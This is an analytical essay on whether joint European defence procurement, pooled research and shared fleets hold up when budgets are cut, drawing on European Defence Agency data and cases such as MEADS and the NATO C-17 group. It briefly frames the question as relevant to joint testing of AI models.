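# Durability of joint defence procurement and pooled research when budgets are cut, and what it suggests for joint AI testing

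## What do defence ministries pool, and in what forms?

Defence ministries buy most of their equipment alone. In 2007 the 26 countries then taking part in the European Defence Agency spent €32.3 billion on equipment. According to the agency's *Defence Data 2007*, ministries bought 79% of it on their own and the rest with at least one other government. A common claim is that ministries pool their money while budgets grow and return to national programmes when money runs short. But a budget cut might also drive ministries together, because partners in a joint project split the cost of design and place larger orders.

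Whether joint work survives budget cuts is also a question for the testing of artificial intelligence. Several governments have set up public institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, to evaluate advanced AI models, and these institutes run some of their tests with one another, with AI companies and with independent evaluators. Part of the work is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm. The money comes from public budgets, company revenue and donations, all of which can shrink in a financial downturn. Joint AI testing is only a few years old, while defence cooperation has a much longer record. *Joint Procurements in Building National Defence* (Kanniainen and Lehtonen, 2018) cites a count of 59 collaborative acquisition projects in Europe between the early 1950s and 2008.

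Three bodies organise much of Europe's joint defence work. The European Defence Agency (EDA), which EU governments created in 2004, helps their ministries plan, research and buy together, and collects their spending figures. NATO's support agency, the NSPA, buys and manages equipment for groups of allies. OCCAR, whose founding treaty France, Germany, Italy and Britain signed in 1998, manages joint armament programmes for the governments that pay for them.

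### Joint procurement

In joint procurement, two or more governments buy the same equipment through a shared order or contract. In the simplest cases they buy off the shelf, which means buying a finished model from an existing maker, often abroad, instead of paying for a new design. Finland and Estonia have done this twice, with an air-surveillance radar around 2009 and K9 self-propelled howitzers in 2017.

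The ministries first agree on what they want and when. They then sign with the maker as a group, or the smaller buyer uses the larger one's contract and prices, an arrangement purchasing specialists call piggy-backing. Each government normally pays for the units it orders and owns them on delivery. Until the contract is signed, a partner can leave the talks, and several have. Denmark quit a Nordic helicopter purchase that Finland, Sweden and Norway went on to complete. Kanniainen and Lehtonen searched the trade press and found only 11 European initiatives of this kind, though they may have missed some. The three that had collapsed were all Czech-Slovak, one each for fighters, transport aircraft and radar.

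Money is only one reason for such failures. Countries' equipment wears out in different years, and their ministries want different things from its replacement. In the Nordic case, Finland wanted a transport helicopter, Denmark a rescue helicopter and Norway one for hunting submarines, while Sweden wanted one aircraft that could do all three, with Swedish electronics.

### Joint development and juste retour

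In joint development, the partners pay to design new equipment, usually with production to follow. Examples include the Eurofighter combat aircraft and the FREMM frigate, which France and Italy produced together. Marrone (2012) explains in *Defence Spending in Europe in Light of the Economic Crisis* that European governments have used such programmes since the 1980s for equipment they considered too expensive to develop alone.

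In the usual arrangement, governments sign a memorandum of understanding that fixes what each will pay, and a joint management agency then signs the contracts with industry. The United States, Germany and Italy did this for MEADS, a mobile air-defence system they set out to develop in the 1990s. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the American share of the first phase was 60%, the German 25% and the Italian 15%.

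Ownership of what the money produces depends on the agreement. Under OCCAR's treaty, the *Convention on the Establishment of the Organisation for Joint Armament Cooperation* (UK Government, 2007), prototypes, tooling and test beds remain the property of the states that funded them, and those states may all use them. A state that wants to leave OCCAR altogether must consult the other members and then give written notice. Its withdrawal takes effect six months later. It must meet its commitments up to that date, and any still outstanding remain in force afterwards. The participating states agree separate financial terms for each programme.

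Work for national industry is a large part of what a government expects in return for its share. *Juste retour*, French for "fair return", is the rule that each partner's industry receives work in proportion to what its government pays. Under a strict version, a country that pays a quarter of the cost gets a quarter of the contracts, whether or not its firms are the best or the cheapest. OCCAR's founders gave up this calculation for individual programmes and instead look for a rough balance across several programmes and years, which OCCAR's *Policies & Methods* calls "global balance". A country may get less than its share of work on a helicopter and make up the difference on a missile. OCCAR's staff keep the tally, and its supervisory board decides whether an imbalance needs correcting.

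### What a partner still owes when it leaves

A partner that leaves a joint contract usually has to keep paying for a while or compensate the others. This obligation is its termination liability, and the amount depends heavily on when the partner leaves.

France was to have been a fourth partner in MEADS, but GAO recorded that it withdrew because of budget problems before the others signed their memorandum in May 1996. It therefore never took on the memorandum's obligations. The United States, by contrast, was bound by exit terms when it decided in 2011 to go no further than the development phase. Army Secretary John McHugh told senators the partners had agreed that any nation leaving before a set "proof of concept" date must pay everything it would have paid up to that date, Rutherford reported in the trade paper Defense Daily. Senator John McCain complained that quitting would cost taxpayers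 as much as carrying on.

About $804 million of the American share of MEADS remained to be spent between 2011 and 2013. In its *U.S. MEADS Decision Fact Sheet* (2011), the US Defense Department argued that stopping at once would divert much of the partners' money to paying off contractors, when the same money could finish the prototypes. Defense Daily quoted the Pentagon's comptroller, Robert Hale, as telling reporters that the department would let the programme "run out" to avoid termination liability.

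When American funding for 2013 did not arrive, Germany and Italy sent a letter of protest, which the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published in part. The two governments expected formal notice, American funding until the withdrawal took effect, and payment of every contract cost that the American action caused. Their first estimate of the damage to themselves was more than $400 million. They had the most to gain from a high estimate, but the figure gives an idea of the sums a departing partner may have to argue over.

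A country cannot always know in advance what it will have to pay to leave a joint programme. Canada had promised $550 million over the life of the American-led F-35 fighter programme, and its partners had already included that money in their plans for development and tooling. In testimony on openparliament.ca, an official told Canadian parliamentarians that withdrawing would mean negotiating a payment, which he could not put a figure on but said "would not be insignificant".

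### Pooled research

Governments also jointly fund research whose results they may all use. Most of this is research and technology (R and T), which covers basic research, applied research and technology demonstrations carried out before anyone designs a particular system. In 2007 ministers from 20 countries signed an agreement for a €55 million joint programme on force protection, which means protecting soldiers from attack. The European Defence Agency's *EU Ministers Pledge Action to Create Integrated and Competitive European Defence Industrial* presented the programme's funding mechanism as a precedent for later research.

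Split evenly, €55 million is less than €3 million per country. A finance ministry looking for large savings would gain little by cutting it, though a small programme may also have few people to defend it. The incentives to stay also differ from those in a weapons programme, because the product is mostly knowledge. A ministry that leaves keeps what its scientists have already learned, and has no half-built aircraft to abandon or production order to lose. Unless the agreement binds it for longer, it can finish the current programme and decline to sign the next one.

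### Pooled ownership

In the fourth form, several governments jointly own or operate a fleet or facility and share its running costs. This works well for large transport aircraft, because a small country may need one for only a few weeks a year.

Twelve countries signed a memorandum in 2008 to buy and operate three Boeing C-17 transports together. They used NATO as the legal entity for the purchase, and Hungary registered the aircraft and provided the base at Pápa, according to NATO's *Strategic airlift* (2026). Each member contributes to the purchase, pays operating costs at the end of each year, and requests flight hours from a team at the base, officials said in *NATO Forces Closer to Attaining C-17s* (2008). The memorandum runs until 2038, according to Jennings's *SAC to decide on extending Heavy Airlift Wing*.

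When a country leaves a shared fleet, the remaining members are worse off, because the aircraft cost about the same to keep however many countries use them. Denmark, Slovakia and Latvia left the C-17 group in 2008, before the first aircraft arrived. General Roger Brady, then commander of US Air Forces in Europe, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the remaining countries had signed up for 3,100 flying hours a year against a contractual minimum of 3,500. He expected the gap to close once people had used the aircraft.

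NATO itself owns a second shared fleet, of Airbus A330 tankers that refuel other aircraft in flight. Participating countries share the costs in proportion to their use, according to Shephard Media's *Heavy demand for NATO's aerial tanker fleet puts capacity under pressure*. When there were six of them, their commitments totalled 11,000 flight hours, as listed in NSPA's *The Multinational Multi-Role Tanker Transport Fleet*. Germany had taken 5,500 of these hours, and Norway and the Czech Republic 100 each. On those figures, a German exit would leave half the hours unfunded, compared with less than 1% for a Norwegian exit.

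Some allies share aircraft without owning them. Nine countries jointly charter Antonov An-124 freighters under a contract they renew every few years, and a member can leave at renewal with no aircraft to dispose of. Sixteen countries had signed up when the charter began in 2006, and ten remained at the end of 2016, by NATO's account. The C-17 group has 12 members now, the same number as at its founding. This fits the idea that long commitments keep partners from leaving, but it compares only two cases, and the governments set up the charter to serve only until they could find something permanent.

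### The 2007 benchmarks

In November 2007 EU defence ministers agreed that at least 35% of their equipment spending and 20% of their research and technology spending should go to European collaborative projects. In 2006 the shares had been 20.9% and 9.6%. CORDIS's *EU ministers call for more defence research and technology* reported that the European Defence Agency (EDA) would check progress every year. The targets are voluntary and have no deadline, and they apply to all the countries taken together, so no single ministry can miss them. EU governments later repeated the 35% figure as a commitment under PESCO, a framework for closer defence cooperation. The EDA's *Defence Data 2019-2020* (2021) records that they were still short of both targets in 2020.

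These figures are an imperfect guide to whether cooperation survives budget cuts, because they leave out some joint projects. A project counts as European collaboration only if at least two EU defence ministries agree to it and partners from outside the EU hold less than half. MEADS would not qualify because the American share was 60%, even though two EU governments were paying for it. The benchmark is also a percentage, so it can fall while cooperation holds steady. Between 2006 and 2007, collaborative equipment spending rose slightly from €6.08 billion to €6.11 billion, but its share fell by two points to 18.9% because ministries spent €3 billion more on national purchases.

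### What "going national" can mean

People who say that a ministry "reverted" after leaving a joint programme may mean that it replaced the joint project with a national one, bought a foreign product off the shelf, or bought nothing.

The American exit from MEADS belongs to the first group. Inside Defense reported that the programme had run $1 billion over budget on the American side and about 30 months late. The US Army would also have had to modernise its existing Patriot missiles while it waited. The United States could fall back on a system of its own, which many governments cannot do. Estonia makes no howitzers, so if it had left the joint order with Finland, it would realistically have had to buy another foreign gun or go without. European ministries had relied heavily on American equipment since long before the financial crisis, and Marrone considers that reliance a lasting feature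 of their procurement.

He also describes the third outcome. As budgets fell after 2009, ministries ordered fewer items, postponed purchases and cancelled some plans, and they told one another little about what they were cutting. A joint project cancelled in this way is weak evidence that ministries turn to national projects when budgets fall, since a purely national project might have been cancelled in the same cuts.

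The official statistics obscure these differences. When a ministry leaves a joint programme and buys alone, its spending counts as "national", whether the seller is domestic or foreign. A cancelled purchase disappears from the figures, which can raise or lower the collaborative share even if no new project has started. Suppose ministries spend €100 million on equipment, €20 million of it jointly. If they cancel €20 million of national orders, the collaborative share rises from 20% to 25%. If they cancel €10 million of joint orders instead, it falls to 11%.

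## Did joint procurement shrink when budgets were cut and grow when they rose?

In the European Defence Agency's main series, the share of equipment spending that goes to European collaborative projects peaked in the middle of the budget cuts that followed the 2008 financial crisis, halved within two years, and later fell through most of a long period of budget growth. This does not match the pattern we would expect if ministries pooled money in good years and withdrew it in bad ones. However, the series has gaps and revisions large enough to change the answer.

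### The share from 2005 to 2020

The European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2019-2020* gives 16 years of figures for the 26 countries that belonged to the agency after Britain left the EU. The figures exclude Britain in every year. These countries' total defence spending fell to €159 billion in 2014, in 2020 prices, then rose every year to €198 billion in 2020.

The table also shows the share of their budgets that ministries spent on investment (equipment plus research and development), because a ministry that cuts its total budget may still protect its equipment orders.

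| Year | Total defence spending | Investment as % of total spending | European collaborative share of equipment spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Before the cuts | 16.8% | 19% |
| 2006 | Before the cuts | 17.8% | 18% |
| 2007 | Before the cuts | 18.9% | 18% |
| 2008 | Years of cuts | 19.5% | 22% |
| 2009 | Years of cuts | 19.7% | 21% |
| 2010 | Years of cuts | 21.0% | 19% |
| 2011 | Years of cuts | 18.5% | 25% |
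| 2012 | Years of cuts | 19.7% | 16% |
| 2013 | Years of cuts | 19.1% | 12% |
| 2014 | Years of cuts | 16.6% | 19% |
| 2015 | Growth | 17.0% | 18% |
| 2016 | Growth | 17.1% | 21% |
| 2017 | Growth | 18.6% | 20% |
| 2018 | Growth | 19.8% | 16% |
| 2019 | Growth | 22.3% | 13% |
| 2020 | Growth | 22.2% | 11% |

The collaborative share averaged about 18% in 2005-07, 19% in the years of cuts and 16.5% in the years of growth. If cooperation followed budgets, the share would have averaged more in the growth years than in the years of cuts. The yearly changes fit that pattern no better. The share fell in four of the seven years of cuts, as expected, but rose in only one of the six years of growth.

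The result depends partly on when the cuts began. Ministries at first protected investment, which rose to 21% of defence spending in 2010 before falling to 16.6% in 2014, so money for equipment ran short later than money for defence overall. If 2011 counts as the first year of cuts, the share averaged 19.5% before the cuts and 18% during them. That is a small fall, as the claim predicts, but the growth years still have the lowest average.

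### What happened in 2011

The collaborative share of equipment spending peaked in 2011 more because total spending fell than because cooperation grew. The European Defence Agency (2013) reported that the share rose from 21.2% in 2010 to 25.2% in 2011, on figures that include Britain. Ministries cut equipment spending by 15% in 2011, to €29.2 billion, and spent €7.3 billion of it on European joint projects, according to the defence news site Battle Updates.

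A 15% cut implies that they had spent about €34.4 billion on equipment in 2010. The joint part of that, at 21.2%, was also about €7.3 billion. So joint spending hardly changed in the first year of sharp equipment cuts, and the cut fell on other purchases, nearly all of them national. Ministries may have chosen to spare joint projects, or contracts may have bound them to continue.

A few countries accounted for much of this spending. Italy spent 62.8% of its equipment money on European joint projects in 2011, Spain 49.3% and Germany 41.6%, according to national figures from the European Defence Agency. France spent 17.5%, Sweden 2.4% and Estonia 0.3%. Italy, Spain and Germany were Britain's partners in the Eurofighter, which was then in production. Changes in deliveries on one such programme from year to year could raise or lower the share for all of Europe.

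### Countries that did not report

Joint spending is so concentrated that one government's missing figures can also distort the European total. The table shows the share falling from 25% to 16% in 2012, but one government did not report its joint spending that year. Among the other 25, European joint procurement rose by 16.5% between 2011 and 2012, according to Defence Turkey's *EDA Published Defence Data for 2012*. That comparison probably includes Britain, which the table leaves out, so the two sets of figures do not match exactly. Even so, the rise suggests that much of the apparent fall in 2012 came from the missing figures.

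A missing return has this effect because of how the agency appears to calculate the share. For 2021 it divided the joint spending reported by 14 governments by the equipment spending of all 26, so a government that doesn't report its joint spending is counted as having none. Suppose members spend a total of €100 million on equipment, €25 million of it jointly, and one country accounts for €12 million of the total and €7.5 million of the joint part. If that country reports only its total, the European share falls from 25% to 17.5%, although no ministry has changed what it buys.

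The further fall to 12% in 2013 is harder to dismiss. European joint procurement came to €3.0 billion that year, in 2020 prices, the lowest sum in the series. The European Defence Agency reported a sharp decrease and called the trend "worrisome", but it also warned that several governments had supplied no joint figures since 2012.

The 2014 figures fit the claim badly. Equipment spending reached its low point of about €21 billion, yet the collaborative share recovered to 19%. Joint spending was therefore about €4 billion, a third more than in 2013. Some of this recovery may again reflect who reported, so the published share after 2011 is best read as a minimum.

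### Two versions of the growth years

Another problem is that the European Defence Agency published two versions of the figures for 2017 to 2019. *Defence Data 2018-2019* (2021) gives shares of 27%, 26% and 20% for those years, while the next edition gives 20%, 16% and 13%. The two editions agree on every year before 2017.

Both editions put total equipment spending in 2019 at between €34 billion and €35 billion, so the revision was to joint spending. The earlier edition put joint spending that year at €7 billion. The later figure was about €4.7 billion, judging by the 13% fall that the agency reported for 2020. The agency did not explain the change, but one large country correcting the figures it submitted could account for it.

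The revision can reverse the comparison between cuts and growth. The next table gives the average share for each period under different assumptions. The last two rows use the earlier edition's figures for 2017-19 and keep the later edition's 11% for 2020.

| Figures used | Before the cuts | Years of cuts | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later edition, cuts from 2008 | 18.3% | 19.1% | 16.5% |
| Later edition, cuts from 2008, omitting 2012 and 2013 | 18.3% | 21.2% | 16.5% |
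| Later edition, cuts from 2011 | 19.5% | 18.0% | 16.5% |
| Earlier edition for 2017-19, cuts from 2008 | 18.3% | 19.1% | 20.5% |
| Earlier edition for 2017-19, cuts from 2011 | 19.5% | 18.0% | 20.5% |

Only the last row fully fits the claim, with a fall during the cuts and a recovery afterwards. But the differences are at most two and a half percentage points, smaller than several of the year-to-year changes in the series.

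The two sets of figures differ just as much on the amounts spent. In the later figures, ministries spent about €4 billion on European joint projects in 2014 and €4.1 billion in 2020, while their total equipment spending rose from €21 billion to €36 billion. Almost none of the extra €15 billion went to European joint projects. In the earlier figures, joint spending reached a record €7.4 billion in 2017, and between 2014 and 2019 it grew slightly faster than total equipment spending.

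The agency kept the lower figures in its next edition, which is some reason to prefer them. But only 11 governments reported joint procurement for 2020, so the actual decline may have been less steep than these figures show.

### What the series can show about cause

The series is good enough to reject the strong claim that joint procurement rises and falls with budgets from year to year. It cannot show why the share changed, because several things besides the budget can affect it.

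The joint share of equipment spending can fall even if no country leaves a joint project, because countries' budgets grow at different speeds. Suppose two countries each spend €50 million on equipment, and the first spends half of it jointly while the second buys everything alone. The joint share is 25%. If the second country doubles its budget and keeps buying alone, the share falls to 17%, although joint spending is still €25 million. In 2020 three governments put more than 35% of their equipment money into European projects and two others more than 20%, so rapid budget growth in other countries would lower the average in the same way.

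Ministries pay for major equipment over several years, often long after signing the contract. The high share in 2011 may therefore reflect decisions governments made before the crisis, and the low shares in 2018-20 could be a delayed effect of the cuts, if ministries short of money had started fewer joint programmes.

There is some evidence for such a delay. The European Defence Agency reported at the time that ministries cut research and development by 29.1% in real terms between 2006 and 2013, but equipment purchases by only 5.3%. Fewer new designs in those years would have left fewer joint products to buy later. The claim might therefore be right about decisions to cooperate even though it fails for spending in the same year. Testing this would require the dates on which governments started and left individual programmes.

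The series also contains only one long period of cuts. Members' total defence spending, including Britain's, fell by 11% between 2007 and 2013, according to the defence news site DefenceTalk. These governments all went through the same crisis at about the same time, so their experience is closer to one test than to 26 independent ones.

The pandemic brought a second recession in 2020. The members' economies shrank by 6%, but their defence spending grew by 5%. European joint procurement still fell by 13%, and its share of equipment spending fell to 11%, the lowest in the series. This fits poorly with the idea that ministries cooperate less because defence money is short, since they had more to spend that year.

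### Rearmament from 2021 to 2025

European governments then increased defence spending faster than at any time in the earlier data, and joint procurement at first grew too. In 2021 ministries spent €7.9 billion on European joint projects, almost twice as much as in 2020, and the share recovered to 18%, according to the European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2020-2021* (2022). The agency attributed part of the rise to better reporting, since 14 governments sent figures that year.

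There is no published share for 2022, 2023 or 2024. Only nine governments reported joint procurement for 2022, too few for a meaningful analysis according to the European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2022* (2023). The agency's *Defence Data 2023-2024* (2024) counted 14 for 2023, and its *Defence Data 2024-2025* (2025) counted 12 for 2024. Its *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026), for which 19 of the 27 members reported, has a usable figure again.

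| Year | Equipment spending, in that year's prices | Governments reporting European joint procurement | European collaborative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €36 billion | 11 | 11% |
| 2021 | €43 billion | 14 | 18% |
| 2022 | €48.6 billion | 9 | Not published |
| 2023 | €61 billion | 14 | Not published |
| 2024 | €88 billion | 12 | Not published |
| 2025 | €115 billion | 19 | 11% |

Total defence spending reached €418 billion in 2025, a fifth more than in 2024 in real terms. The European share was 11%, the same as in 2020. Eight more governments reported in 2025 than in 2020, so missing reports are a weaker explanation for the low figure this time.

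Joint procurement appears to have grown in euros as budgets rose, while ministries' other purchases grew much faster. If the 11% applies to the full €115 billion, ministries spent about €12.7 billion on European projects, compared with €7.9 billion in 2021. Inflation accounts for part of the increase.

Counting joint projects with partners outside the EU raises the 2025 figure to 24%. Those projects made much less difference in 2011, when they raised the collaborative share of equipment spending from 25.2% for European projects alone to 27.1% in total. Ministries may have kept up cooperation better than the European figure suggests, but with partners outside the EU.

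Britain's departure from the EU probably explains some of the shift. A joint project between Britain and one EU country counted as European in 2011, but it no longer does because at least two EU ministries must take part. Changes in membership and reporting also make the comparison approximate. Still, the 24% figure makes a general return to national programmes unlikely, and it is far too low to indicate a surge in cooperation during the fastest growth on record.

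### Why ministries bought alone when money was plentiful

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, ministries wanted equipment quickly to replace weapons they had given to Ukraine and fill gaps left by the years of cuts. According to the European Defence Agency's report for 2023-2024, this led them to buy finished products, often from makers outside Europe. Buyers thought that European manufacturers lacked capacity and would take longer to deliver.

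Ministries tended to see joint orders as slow and complicated, because several governments must agree before anyone can sign. The agency suggested that the rush to buy finished equipment "may have caused a temporary slowdown" in joint European procurement. It called this assessment indicative, and it had joint figures from only about half its members. The agency also has a reason to present the slowdown as temporary, since part of its job is to promote cooperation.

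The explanation is still plausible. Equipment spending rose by 39% in real terms in 2024 alone. Governments that receive so much money at once will probably spend it first on orders they can place immediately, while a new joint design would take years to reach production. Research and development also received little of the new money. In 2022, 25 of the 27 ministries spent more than 90% of their investment budgets on buying equipment, according to the European Defence Agency.

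Other obstacles had nothing to do with the war. The European Defence Agency listed national industrial interests, bureaucracy, slow decisions and mismatched planning cycles. Several of these applied just as much in the years of cuts, and more money does not remove them.

A larger budget may even weaken the case for cooperation. A ministry that can pay for its preferred equipment alone has less reason to accept a partner's specification in return for a lower price. The spending data are consistent with this but do not prove it, because the war changed both budgets and the urgency of buying equipment.

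Large orders from 2024 were varied. Poland bought attack helicopters for around €9 billion, and Germany ordered submarines for €4.7 billion. Denmark and Sweden jointly bought infantry fighting vehicles for roughly €2.3 billion. Italy's parliament approved a national order of 24 Eurofighters for €7.47 billion. The Eurofighter was developed jointly, so even a national order can depend on cooperation that governments paid for decades earlier.

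Governments can also buy off-the-shelf equipment together, as Finland and Estonia had done with their howitzers. In the recent rearmament, the European Defence Agency set up shared contracts for 155mm artillery ammunition, and by 2024 governments had ordered more than €350 million worth through them. Ammunition suits joint buying because armies use up large quantities of it and many fire the same calibre.

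### EU money for joint orders

The EU has tried to change these incentives by paying governments to buy together. Its first scheme, EDIRPA, had €310 million for joint purchases. In 2024 it gave €60 million to each of five purchases. France led nine countries buying Mistral 3 air-defence missiles, six countries bought the IRIS-T SLM air-defence system, and Finland, Latvia, Sweden and Germany bought armoured vehicles. The other two purchases were of artillery ammunition.

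The five purchases were worth more than €11 billion, so the grants covered less than 3% of the cost. A subsidy that small might help pay for coordinating an order, but it would rarely persuade a ministry to buy equipment it did not want. Some of these governments would probably have bought together without the grants.

Security Action for Europe (SAFE) is far larger. It offers EU governments up to €150 billion in loans for defence purchases, with payouts ending in 2030. A purchase must normally involve at least two member states to qualify. Governments have to repay the money, so they benefit mainly from cheaper credit. A country that pays high interest on its own debt therefore gains more than one that can already borrow as cheaply as the EU.

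At 2025 spending levels, reaching the EU's 35% benchmark for joint procurement would have required ministries to spend about €40 billion on European projects, some €28 billion more than they seem to have spent. If governments drew the full €150 billion in loans evenly over five years, they would have €30 billion a year. That could close the gap if every loan paid for a joint European order that would not otherwise have happened.

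The effect will almost certainly be smaller. Some loans can go to purchases by a single country under the exceptions, and others may replace national money that governments would have spent on the same joint order. Equipment budgets are also still growing, so reaching 35% will take more joint spending.

The early response is mixed. The European Defence Agency says governments have begun to open existing contracts to one another through an online platform it built. This is piggy-backing on a larger scale, and it suits a scheme with a short deadline because nobody has to negotiate a new contract. But if a country joins a neighbour's order for equipment it had already chosen, the collaborative share could rise without much change in what ministries buy.

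SAFE is part of a wider EU package that also lets governments exceed the usual limits on public deficits. The agency found that only a limited number of governments had made full use of these measures. It could not yet say how much SAFE had contributed to 2026 defence budgets, but expected to know more in 2027. The 11% share for 2025 is therefore a baseline for judging the loans and gives little evidence of whether they work.

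The European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP) is meant to continue EDIRPA's support for joint purchases and to strengthen arms production. The original proposal provided €1.5 billion for 2025-27 and included possible exemptions from value-added tax (VAT). Such an exemption could be worth more to a ministry than a grant on the scale of EDIRPA's, because VAT commonly adds around a fifth to the price, but the national treasury would lose the revenue.

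EDIP also created a category called European Defence Projects of Common Interest, for equipment that several governments want to develop together. These projects have €325 million for 2026 and 2027 combined, about 0.3% of what ministries spent on equipment in 2025 alone. Funding after that depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which governments have not yet agreed.

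## Why would a budget cut push a ministry out of a joint programme, or keep it in?

As European defence budgets began to fall in 2009, many observers expected ministries to cooperate more on joint programmes to save money. Others feared that ministries would drop their joint commitments and protect national programmes.

Giegerich (2010), in *Shrinking Budgets*, thought a general retreat from cooperation unlikely, and pointed out that defence had remained mostly national. Governments often offered multinational plans equipment they meant to buy anyway. But he saw no surge in cooperation either, since governments were announcing cuts without coordinating them. He expected groups of governments to keep cooperating on particular projects where it suited them. If the crisis did bring them closer together, he thought it would do so over the following years, once they had dealt with their immediate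 deficits.

*What the economic crisis will mean for European defence*, Valasek's paper for the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, warned that multinational programmes might suffer a disproportionate share of the cuts. Valasek wrote that ministries' instinct would be to protect purchases that create jobs at home. He thought this could be a mistake and advised them to cooperate instead, because the most complex systems cost so much that ministries can afford them only by sharing the development costs. Some of the optimism about cooperation at the time was advice of this kind, which is weak evidence of what ministries would do.

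Rising equipment prices give ministries a reason to share costs even without a crisis. According to the defence economist Keith Hartley, a Hunter fighter cost £4.6 million in 1955, in 2012 prices, while its modern replacement, the Typhoon, costs £72 million. The Typhoon is far more capable, but it costs almost 16 times as much, so a ministry whose budget only keeps up with inflation can afford fewer aircraft in each generation. *Solving the European Defence Market puzzle* (Vagt, Kluth and colleagues, 2018) reports that Britain had £74 billion of unfunded defence commitments in 2010, over a third of which it could not have afforded even without the financial crisis.

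### The square-root rule

Joint development usually costs more in total than a national programme, because the partners want different features and divide the work among more firms. Defence economists use the rule of thumb that if one country would pay €10 billion to develop a system, *n* partners together would pay €10 billion times the square root of *n*. If they split this equally, each pays €10 billion divided by the square root of *n*.

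| Partners | Total development cost | Each partner pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10 billion | €10 billion |
| 2 | €14.1 billion | €7.1 billion |
| 3 | €17.3 billion | €5.8 billion |
| 4 | €20 billion | €5 billion |

If one of four partners leaves, the other three pay about €5.8 billion each. If two leave, the remaining two pay about €7.1 billion each. Both shares are below the €10 billion it would cost to develop the system alone, so the rule by itself predicts that ministries will stay.

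However, this calculation assumes that the total cost falls when a partner leaves, as if the remaining countries had started the programme without it. That is unlikely halfway through development, when engineers have already designed the aircraft to satisfy four air forces and companies in four countries have set up to build parts of it. If the total stays at €20 billion after one partner leaves, the other three pay €6.7 billion each. If a second leaves, the last two pay €10 billion each, which is the full price of a national programme. One departure could therefore lead to others, especially if the remaining partners are also short of money.

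In *The European armaments industry at the crossroads*, Moravcsik traces the cost rule to a 1976 article by Jean-Laurens Delpech, a senior French official, and calls it a back-of-the-envelope estimate with no empirical basis. In Moravcsik's account, Delpech applied the square root to the weapon's unit cost, so an aircraft with four partners would cost twice as much as a national one. Under that version, no ministry would save money by joining. Delpech also claimed that a programme's length rises with the cube root of the number of partners, which would make a four-country programme about 60% longer than a national one.

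Heuninckx (2008), in *A Primer to Collaborative Defence Procurement in Europe*, is more favourable to the rule, which he applies to total research and development costs, as in the table, and considers a reasonably good estimate. He cites a 1980 study of European aircraft by the American research organisation RAND, which also mentions other formulas. He adds that each partner usually pays about 70% to 75% of what a similar national programme would cost. The rule gives 71% for two partners but only 50% for four, so the two estimates agree only for small partnerships. The rule is useful for showing how costs shift when a partner leaves, but too uncertain to predict what a particular programme will save.

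### How much do partners save?

Estimates of how much a joint programme saves vary widely. Heuninckx cites an opponent of joint programmes who put the saving at only about 5%, after counting the cost of keeping old equipment in service while the new system is delayed. On a €10 billion programme that would be €500 million, whereas the square-root rule gives €2.9 billion for each of two partners. Heuninckx considers the 5% figure misleading because national programmes also run late. He worked for OCCAR, which manages joint programmes, but wrote in a personal capacity.

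*Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations* (Hartley and Braddon, 2014) found no evidence that development takes longer when more countries take part. This counts against Delpech's claim that development time rises with the cube root of the number of partners. The paper's data were limited, but a comparison of Boeing with Airbus, which several European countries built up together, supported the same conclusion.

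Joint programmes often lose time before development begins, while governments negotiate requirements, funding and the division of work. A budget cut is particularly dangerous during these talks because a ministry can still leave without penalty.

Joint programmes also have a better record on cost than their reputation suggests. Moravcsik compared what fighters cost for a given level of performance and found European joint programmes slightly more efficient on average than European national ones. The Tornado, which Britain, Germany and Italy developed together, came in no more than 10% to 15% over budget after adjustments for inflation, exchange rates and changes in specification. But Vagt and colleagues note that later researchers have disputed Moravcsik's view. These comparisons are also hard to make because nobody can observe what the same aircraft would have cost as a national project.

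*Juste retour* can use up much of the saving. According to Heuninckx, the rule can raise a programme's cost by 33% to 100%. With two equal partners, each would then pay between two-thirds and all of what a national programme would cost.

Ordering together also saves money on production, because a larger order lowers the price of each unit. A study of French defence contracts, which Heuninckx cites, found that making 1% more of a product raised total production costs by only 0.86%. On that basis, two countries ordering equal quantities together would pay 9% less per unit than either would alone, and three would pay 14% less. Governments lose much of this benefit if they insist on a separate assembly line in each country.

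Moravcsik puts fixed costs at 30% to 40% of the total for a fighter that one European country develops alone. If three partners joined and the first country's share of those costs halved, it would save 15% to 20% of the total cost, a large sum for a fighter, plus whatever it gained from a longer production run. For equipment that is cheap to design, a country's own orders may be large enough to get a good price, and Moravcsik sees little advantage in negotiating with partners. If savings hold partners together, a budget cut should therefore threaten a joint armoured vehicle more than a joint fighter.

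### What the rule leaves out

The square-root rule compares costs over a whole development programme, but a ministry facing a budget cut has to find money this year. Just over half of EU defence spending went on personnel, and Giegerich noted that ministries have struggled to control this cost without drastic manpower cuts. He thought many would cut equipment and research instead because it was easier. Joining a new programme would not help with this year's shortage, because even if it saved €3 billion over 15 years, the ministry would have to start paying immediately for equipment it would not receive for a decade.

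A cut by one partner also makes the equipment more expensive for the others. Manufacturers spread their fixed costs over fewer units, and their workers get less practice. In aerospace, according to Moravcsik, the unit price commonly falls by 15% to 20% each time production doubles, a steeper fall than in the French study. If one of four equal partners cancels its order, these estimates imply a price rise of roughly 4% to 10% for the other three.

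The other three partners may have no warning of a cancellation if governments plan their cuts separately, as they did after 2008. A ministry may have just settled its reduced budget when a partner's cancellation raises the price. It then has to find more money or reduce its order, and a smaller order raises the price again.

Partners also put pressure on one another to stay. Heuninckx lists this as one of the expected benefits of joint programmes, since a government can cancel a national project without answering to anyone abroad. But he also attributes cost increases in joint programmes to governments that reduced their orders, usually because of cuts to their defence budgets. Diplomatic pressure may prevent open withdrawals more effectively than it prevents reduced orders.

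Valasek expects ministries to abandon joint programmes mainly to protect jobs at home. Yet under *juste retour*, money paid into a joint programme should support roughly as many domestic jobs as the same money spent on a national project. A national project still lets domestic firms keep the leading design roles and avoid sharing exports. But concern for jobs is a much stronger argument against buying a finished foreign product, which may bring little domestic work.

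Governments have used work shares to hold programmes together. The Atlantic Council's *A Better Business Model for Transnational Armaments Cooperation* explains that guaranteeing work to each country's industry, a practice known as *juste retour*, was meant to discourage partners from leaving once development was complete. It adds that the practice leads programmes to choose subcontractors inefficiently and duplicate industrial processes. *Juste retour* therefore reduces the savings from cooperation but gives each government a domestic reason to continue.

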